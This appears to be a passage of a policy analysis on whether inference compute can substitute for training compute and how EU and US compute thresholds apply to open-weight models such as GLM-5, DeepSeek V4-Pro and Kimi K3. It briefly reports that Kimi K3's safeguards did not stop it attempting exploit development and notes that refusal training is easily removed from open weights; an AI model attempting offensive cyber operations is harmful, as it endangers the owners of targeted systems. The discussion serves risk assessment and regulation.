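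The comparison is in tokens, not compute. A model trained with ten times the compute is usually larger, so it uses more compute per token. Under the standard recipe for getting the best model from a training budget, it would have about three times as many parameters, so the smaller models would have needed about 4.5 times the inference compute rather than 14 times. Real models depart from that recipe, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

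The two groups differ in more than training compute. Each curve averages the ten best runs at a given number of tokens, so it combines models from different developers and release dates. For most closed models, the training compute is an outside estimate.

The token counts cover a whole run of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, so even 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks, although its count includes re-sent text. The rate may not hold for attempts hundreds of times longer.

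Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference scaling makes training-compute thresholds less useful, but not useless. At every token budget, the models trained with more compute scored higher. But the token budget at which scores level off has generally grown over time, so an older model's plateau is a poor guide to a newer model's limits.

The disagreement with Ord is therefore mostly about how far the trade-off extends. If each order of magnitude of training compute can be replaced by 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute, 10,000 times the inference compute would replace more than a factor of 1,000 in training compute, enough for Ord's example. But Villalobos and Atkinson expected even combinations of techniques to save only a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute when answers are hard to check. Ord's example is at or beyond the limit for most tasks, and within it only when answers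 are easy to check.

### Small models that reason for longer

The two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger has 117 billion parameters to the smaller's 21 billion and took about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two models' scores at low and high reasoning effort.

The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder tests, perhaps because the smaller model could already do most of what the easier tests required.

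Each of these slopes comes from only two scores, so 5.15 is far less precise than it looks. The post also concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. If the smaller model gains less from extra tokens on hard tests than the larger one does, extra tokens will not close the gap between them on those tests.

Studies of other open models have produced conflicting results on how well a small model can make up for its size. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) tested 19 models on mathematics and science questions. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched ones with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while using less inference compute in total.

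*Scale or Reason?* (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same material, with and without written-out reasoning, and found a less favourable result. At equal size, the reasoning model did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. At equal compute, a larger model without reasoning usually did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy.

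The second study is better evidence about substitution because it kept the training material the same. Prucs and colleagues compared models of different ages from different developers, so some of the small models may have done well because of better training methods. They also found that accuracy levelled off on every test as reasoning got longer, though later on the harder tests. 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, as a long run can mean that the problem is too hard for the model.

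### One task or a billion

Whether it is worth replacing training compute with inference compute depends on how many times someone needs to do a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another took 10²⁶. The larger model can do the task with 10¹⁷ FLOP of inference, while the smaller one needs 1,000 times as much, or 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Tasks completed (invented) | Smaller model: training plus inference | Larger model: training plus inference |
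|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 million | About 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 billion | About 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

For one task, the thousandfold increase in inference compute adds only a ten-thousandth to the smaller model's training compute. This is Ord's strongest point, and it holds because a single run takes so little compute compared with training. The two models have used about the same total compute after a million tasks, but after a billion the smaller model has used 500 times as much.

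A company with many customers therefore has good reason to train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos note that avoiding a threshold through extra inference could be uneconomical for developers, because every use becomes more expensive. This may discourage companies from deliberately staying below a threshold, but it is less of an obstacle to misuse, since an attacker with one target needs the extra inference only once.

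Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, so they would normally start with the strongest public model instead of spending extra inference compute on a weaker one. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 40% more compute per token than the smaller one, because it has 5.1 billion active parameters compared with 3.6 billion. Replacing training compute with inference compute matters most when the stronger model is closed and the best public one is somewhat less capable.

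None of this helps past the plateau, where a larger budget only buys more failures.

### Training longer to save inference

Developers often use more training compute to reduce inference compute, by training a small model for longer than in the standard recipe. The extra training happens once, and every later run needs less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that about 100 times more training compute could reduce the compute per run tenfold at the same performance.

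Repeated sampling strengthens the case for training smaller models on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the compute for a chosen number of attempts to the training compute, and finds the model size that gives the best result for the total. The best choice shifts sharply towards such models when the attempts are counted, and this result still held after further training on example answers.

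*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the standard recipe at about 20 to 25 training tokens per parameter. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 710 per active parameter. The recipe was designed for dense models, so the comparison is rough, but GLM-5's ratio is clearly well above the recommended one. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking relative to the recommended size by about 40% a year.

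This makes published models cheaper for everyone to run, including people who misuse them. A training compute threshold still works fairly well, because the extra computation happens during training and counts towards the total.

### Inference that produces training data

In Ord's second route, a developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra compute, and repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

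The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with only the rules. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of positions to choose its moves, and then trained its network to predict the search results. Ord reports that after 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

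The last number matters most for open-weight models. If a developer trains the benefit of a large inference budget into the weights and publishes them, every user gets that benefit at the normal price per token, so an attacker would need less inference compute.

It is unclear how far this works for language models, because most tasks people give them have no automatic check like the definite winner in a game of Go. Ord thinks the process might level off quickly, or work only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answers. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, because models are small and inference is cheap, but could not observe developers running the full loop.

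Developers commonly train models on the outputs of stronger ones. A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates that generating artificial text with GPT-4o to train Microsoft's phi-4, a weaker model, took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute, which is unusually high. The article also describes DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. A model trained this way can be more capable than its own training compute suggests, because it benefits from the compute used to train the larger model.

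Reinforcement learning also uses inference compute to train models, but possibly inefficiently. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He bases this largely on OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. If gains are measured in percentage points, these scores imply a factor closer to 4,000 than 10,000. Epoch AI thinks the returns to reinforcement learning might be even higher than that.

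### The missing rate for cyber tasks

All these rates come from games, question-answering, mathematics and coding. No public study appears to have measured one for cyberattacks, fraud or any other kind of misuse. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, the technique behind the largest figures in the 2023 report.

Villalobos and Atkinson named hacking as one of the few important tasks where inference compute might replace a very large amount of training compute, because results are easy to check. But they added the condition that failed attempts have only minor consequences, which is often untrue on a monitored network.

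The available cyber results compare models without isolating their training compute. McFadyen and colleagues gave older and newer models the same large token budget, and the newer models' lead was largest on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks. But newer models differ in training methods as well as training compute, so we can't use this result to calculate how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute.

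*Cyber-Zero* (2025) comes closer, but for a different kind of training. It tested a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model on capture-the-flag tasks before and after extra training on cybersecurity problems. The original model solved 2.0% of the tasks with one attempt and 3.0% with two, while the trained version solved 7.7% and 9.6%. The trained version solved more tasks at every number of attempts up to five.

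Each further attempt adds no more, on average, than the one before it. If the second attempt added one percentage point, the original model would need at least seven attempts to match the trained version's first. It could need far more if most of the remaining tasks were beyond its ability. The extra training targeted this kind of task, so it probably helped more than the same amount of general training would have.

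GLM-5.2 stalled partway through "The Last Ones", which suggests that the gains from more inference compute plateau on long attacks. But the plateau moved quickly, since Kimi K3 got further with the same budget a month later.

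## Which models the legal thresholds catch, and what could supplement them

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. Neither counts the inference compute that people use to run a model after its release. The leading open-weight models are close to the EU's threshold and well below California's.

### What each rule counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law's text as of 27 July 2026, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

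According to Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

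Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its basic requirements, but PPC Land reports that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer that charges for commercial use also loses the exemption. Kimi K3 has a restrictive licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so it might not qualify even if it were below the threshold.

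People who modify someone else's model rarely take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Wei and colleagues modified a small open-weight model in 8 hours on one H100 chip, which is about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chip's full 16-bit speed. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of that substitute threshold.

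California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes operations the same developer later uses for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

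SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. However, someone who fine-tunes a published model doesn't become a "frontier developer" unless their own training compute reaches the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

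Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. One pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before they release any model above the threshold, open or closed. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

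The lowest limits are in an agreement proposed by MIRI's technical governance team, under which countries would stop developing superintelligence until there is a safe way to build it. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. These limits would apply whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

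| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Main effect | Later modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Others take on duties if they use over a third of the original compute |
| SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large companies | The developer's own later training counts |
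| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports | Broadly follows SB 53 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Pending bill | 10²⁶ operations | Government testing before release | No separate compute limit |
| MIRI's agreement | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training prohibited | Post-training above 10²³ FLOP prohibited |

### The leading open-weight models

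The formula of 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base version of GLM-5, about a third below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, which comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if the true total were 7% higher.

Both estimates leave out post-training, but a recital in the AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total. Reinforcement learning uses about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model generates while attempting a task. V4-Pro would need about 1.2 trillion such tokens to bring its total to 10²⁵ FLOP, and GLM-5 would need nearly 8 trillion.

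In their 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. The same proportion would bring GLM-5 to 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold, and V4-Pro to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above it. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since R1-Zero, so the real proportions could be larger.

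It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3 exceeds the EU's threshold, because its total size of 2.8 trillion parameters doesn't determine its training compute. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used about 3.2% of its parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Kimi K3 used the same proportion, it would have about 90 billion active parameters. Training it on as many tokens as Kimi K2 would take 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but training it on as many as GLM-5 would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

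Kimi K3.1 Pro's total training compute must be higher than Kimi K3's, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". The post gives no figure.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Main uncertainty | 10²⁴ (MIRI) | 10²⁵ (EU) | 10²⁶ (US laws and bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | At least 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Post-training | Above | Probably below | Below |
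| GLM-5.2 | At least 6.8 × 10²⁴, if it builds on GLM-5's base | Amount of further training | Above | Cannot be decided | Almost certainly below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Post-training | Above | Cannot be decided, but probably above | Almost certainly below |
| Kimi K3 | Roughly 0.8–1.5 × 10²⁵ | Active parameters and training tokens | Above | Cannot be decided from its size | Almost certainly below |

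These estimates come from the formula and the developers' published sizes, though the one for Kimi K3 also relies on assumptions. All four models are well above the limit in MIRI's proposal. None is probably close to the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, since GLM-5 would need about 15 times its base training compute to reach it and V4-Pro more than 10 times.

The uncertainty matters in the EU because a small difference in training compute determines whether a full set of duties applies. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's architecture, as the formula here does, and the other uses the hardware. Outsiders can often apply the first to an open-weight model, but they need the developer's records for the second.

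The EU currently relies on providers' self-reported information. In a November open letter, three organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, called on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Published parameter and token counts alone aren't enough to determine whether a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro exceeds it.

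### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an "initial filter" to find models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger. They would then use tests and risk assessments to decide which safety measures each model needs.

Their main argument is that a regulator could learn of a powerful model before anyone can download it, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can help check the figure without seeing the model.

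The amounts of compute involved are large enough to be hard to hide. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, about a thousand chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and they would take longer at realistic speeds. Small companies and university groups rarely have that much hardware, so a high threshold spares them most of the paperwork.

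Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to dodge, because a developer that cuts training compute usually ends up with a weaker model. This still seems broadly right for the strongest models, since extra inference compute makes up for only part of the difference.

If a harmless model crosses the threshold, follow-up tests will show that it's harmless and only some effort is wasted, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This favours a low threshold with light initial duties, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, and heavier duties only for models that those tests show to be dangerous.

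In the EU, by contrast, France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

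Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would save regulators from examining many weak models, but it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from every open-weight model in the table. The Commission would then have to designate each of them individually to impose the same duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* presents individual designation as a complement to the threshold, for models that match the capabilities of those above it. Designating most of the strongest open-weight models individually would be much slower than presuming systemic risk automatically.

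### What training compute misses

The relationship between training compute and capability was simpler when the EU wrote its rules. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind paper estimates that pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have found ways to get larger gains from less compute. In the paper's example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 probably started from GPT-4o, and its reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, although part of that gain came from longer reasoning when the model answered.

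Adding up all training compute gives the same weight to a FLOP of pre-training and a FLOP of reasoning training. A developer could therefore use reasoning training to make a model much more capable while adding only a small percentage to the total.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large models that they knew of. That advice is now out of date. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more post-training. On the company's own exploit-development test, K3 had a success rate of 33.3% and K3.1 Pro had a success rate of 81.0%. Counting only pre-training compute would give both models the same figure.

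Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, causes a different problem because legal compute counts usually cover the new model's training but not the training of the model it learned from. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's training total wouldn't include the compute used to train Claude.

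The count leaves out agent software and inference budgets. This is partly unavoidable because a developer can't know before release how long people will run a model or what software they will use. A regulator could allow for both by lowering the threshold. If users could add the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator concerned about models at 10²⁵ FLOP would need to set the threshold at 10²⁴. Nobody has measured how large the allowance should be for cyberattacks.

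A threshold low enough to cover most misuse would include a very large number of models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so training it on 32 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold, but it solved most of the Cybench security puzzles. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's prohibition threshold, and a model of that size can write fraudulent messages.

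The EU's lowest tier does cover models like that. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or certain other media. But the duties at that level mainly concern documentation and copyright. Fraud needs so little computation that thresholds are probably the wrong way to limit it, and rules for banks, phone networks and online platforms are likely to work better.

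### Two ways the rules can fail

A rule can miss a dangerous model, or it can cover the model and still not stop its release. The first failure is more likely with GLM-5 and V4 Flash, which seem to fall below the EU's threshold despite their ability on cyber tasks. Lowering the threshold, counting post-training compute properly or designating models after testing would help catch such models.

None of those changes would prevent the second failure. The AI Act doesn't prohibit developers from publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. The provider has to assess and reduce the risks, but if a regulator concludes that it hasn't done enough, people may already have copies. The Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU, which would affect companies that offer it as a service, but it can't delete copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

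Kimi K3 shows why identifying a model isn't enough. UK AISI and CAISI tested it before its release. NIST, the US standards agency that runs CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed. The agencies could publish their findings, but the assessment gave them no power to delay the release.

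The release of Kimi K3 may have been justified, since the model was well behind the best closed models and its weights are useful to researchers and defenders. But no public body had to weigh those benefits against the risks before the weights were irreversibly released. A threshold leads to such a review only if the law requires one for models that cross it.

Jurisdiction adds to the problem, because the laws are European and American while the developers of all four models in the table are Chinese. A developer with customers in the EU has a reason to comply, since the Commission can fine it or restrict its market access. That threat is much weaker against a developer that publishes its weights and earns little in the EU.

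### Capability tests with stated budgets

The most direct way to catch capable models below the threshold is to test them. EU law already allows this, since Article 51 covers any model, whatever its training compute, if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" show that it has high-impact capabilities.

A test needs a stated inference budget because the same model can look safe at one budget and capable at another, as AISI's long runs showed. If developers could choose the budget, they could pass a test by stopping it early.

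A useful rule would require testers to report success rates at several inference compute budgets, along with the number of attempts and the agent scaffold. Regulators could then see whether performance was still rising at the largest budget. For open-weight models, testers should also disable the safeguards and measure how much extra training increases the model's capabilities, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

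The compute for such tests is affordable. Running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 at AISI's average price of $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, so a hundred such test suites would have added less than 0.2% to that. Designing private tasks and paying skilled staff would cost more than the tokens, but governments could share that work across many models.

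Time is a bigger constraint. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave outsiders less than two weeks to test the model before the weights were due. AISI published its results on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out. AISI would need earlier access for its results to affect the release.

Tests can also miss capabilities. Agencies ran only a selection of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to access the model. And because people keep improving agent software after a model's release, a reassuring result may no longer hold months later. Tests therefore work better alongside training compute than as a replacement for it. Regulators can use training compute to decide early which models to test, and the tests can detect gains that training compute doesn't reflect.

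### Inference limits and customer checks

A developer could publish the largest inference budget at which it has tested a model, so that regulators and defenders know how far its safety claims extend. For example, reporting that a model couldn't complete a cyber range with 10 million tokens is a much weaker claim than reporting the same result with 200 million.

A company that hosts a model could go further and limit how many tokens each customer uses, but this would disrupt some ordinary work. Vartziotis and colleagues logged the coding sessions of an engineer who used about 99 million tokens a week. A weekly cap low enough to prevent one full-length run on "The Last Ones" would have interrupted that engineer's work. Puri found the same overlap between lawful and harmful uses of small models. Determined users could also evade a cap by dividing their work among several accounts.

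Verifying customers' identities seems more promising than limiting how much they use. Most people's home computers don't have enough memory to run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they have to use a hosted copy or rent data-centre hardware. A company that checked identities could ban customers who misuse its service and help investigators after an attack. Requiring these checks would affect lawful users much less than capping tokens.

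A company that hosts a model can look for signs of an attack in the prompts and outputs. A company that only rents out the machines may know the customer's name and how many chips they are using, but usually not what the customer is running on them. Training a model at the EU's threshold takes over a million times as much computation as a 100-million-token agent run with GLM-5, so the training run would stand out to a cloud company, while the agent run would look like any other small job.

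Customer checks also have gaps. Criminals can use stolen identities, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already linked attacks to illegal resellers of API access. Some hosts will operate in countries that don't require checks. People who have their own hardware or need only a small model avoid the checks altogether. Customer checks would therefore be most effective against agents that run on very large models, and would do very little to prevent fraud.

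### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also try to make a model less capable of harm before they publish it. Safeguards that teach a model to refuse are easy to remove from open weights. Removing them doesn't give the model a skill it never learned, although someone can still teach it that skill.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is unusually informative because the company measured how training affected the model's hacking skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

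The company then compared the two versions on its own unpublished test, in which an agent must write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

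| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, all data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released version kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

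Extra attempts could make up for some of the loss. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released version would need four or five attempts to match the other version's three-attempt score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more, and some tasks may have become impossible. Moonshot could test this by publishing both versions' success rates at higher numbers of attempts. If the gap closed quickly, that would suggest data removal mainly increases the compute an attack needs, whereas a lasting gap would suggest it removed some of the model's ability.

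Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the comparison, because it requires the unreleased version. The agent also received the source code and a hint for each task, so the test doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws on its own. The released version later performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's ranges, so the missing data didn't keep it far behind the best closed models, though the unreleased version might have done better.

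Moonshot filtered only the data it used after Kimi K3 had finished pre-training, and removing data earlier might have a larger effect. But general programming skill carries over to security work, so a developer may not be able to remove much more without making the model worse at ordinary coding. Moonshot's result doesn't show where that limit is.

One developer's restraint also has little effect if others don't follow. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone looking for the model best at writing exploits could choose DeepSeek's. Regulators could still ask every developer to measure its model with and without hazardous data. That would show whether excluding the data works better in biology, where general skills may overlap less with dangerous ones.

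### Early access for defenders

Developers can also give defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can find a flaw, software companies have perhaps four to seven months to fix it before an open-weight model can find it too, based on AISI's estimate of the capability lag. They can use that time only if they have access to the closed model and enough staff to act on what it finds.

Moonshot has adopted a rule of this kind for itself. Maier reports that the company doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability, and that it says closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot adds that published weights help people check old code, which rarely gets a security review.

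The rule gives defenders some warning, but it sets no upper limit on capability, because the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises as closed models improve. If closed models become so dangerous that three months of repairs aren't enough, Moonshot would still release a model under the rule. A fixed capability limit would avoid that problem, but it would be harder to agree on and would cost the developer more.

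A gap between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights could serve the same purpose. During the gap, the developer can still monitor use and withdraw the model. The planned gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was too short for much repair work, especially at organisations that take a month to install updates. A longer gap would let testers and software companies use the model itself instead of guessing its capabilities from closed models.

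### What still works after people download the weights

| Measure | Effect after download |
|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | The developer may still have duties, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Capability tests | Results can warn defenders, but can't change the copies |
| Published inference limits | They still say what the tests covered, but users can exceed them |
| Customer checks | They still work for hosted models and, less well, for rented hardware |
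| Data removal | It still works until someone trains the missing skills back in |
| Early access for defenders | Fixes keep working on every system that has installed them |

Fixing flaws has the most durable effect. Once a flaw is fixed, an attacker can't exploit it with a larger token budget or more attempts, although they may find a different one. Fixes also protect against attacks that use any model, including closed models and those below any threshold.

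How long data removal lasts depends on how much training it takes to reverse. No published test has measured this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone could spend more than 10²⁴ FLOP retraining a model of that size without reaching the EU's one-third limit, so the law would provide little protection. MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is stricter, but it is still thousands of times the compute that Wei and colleagues used.
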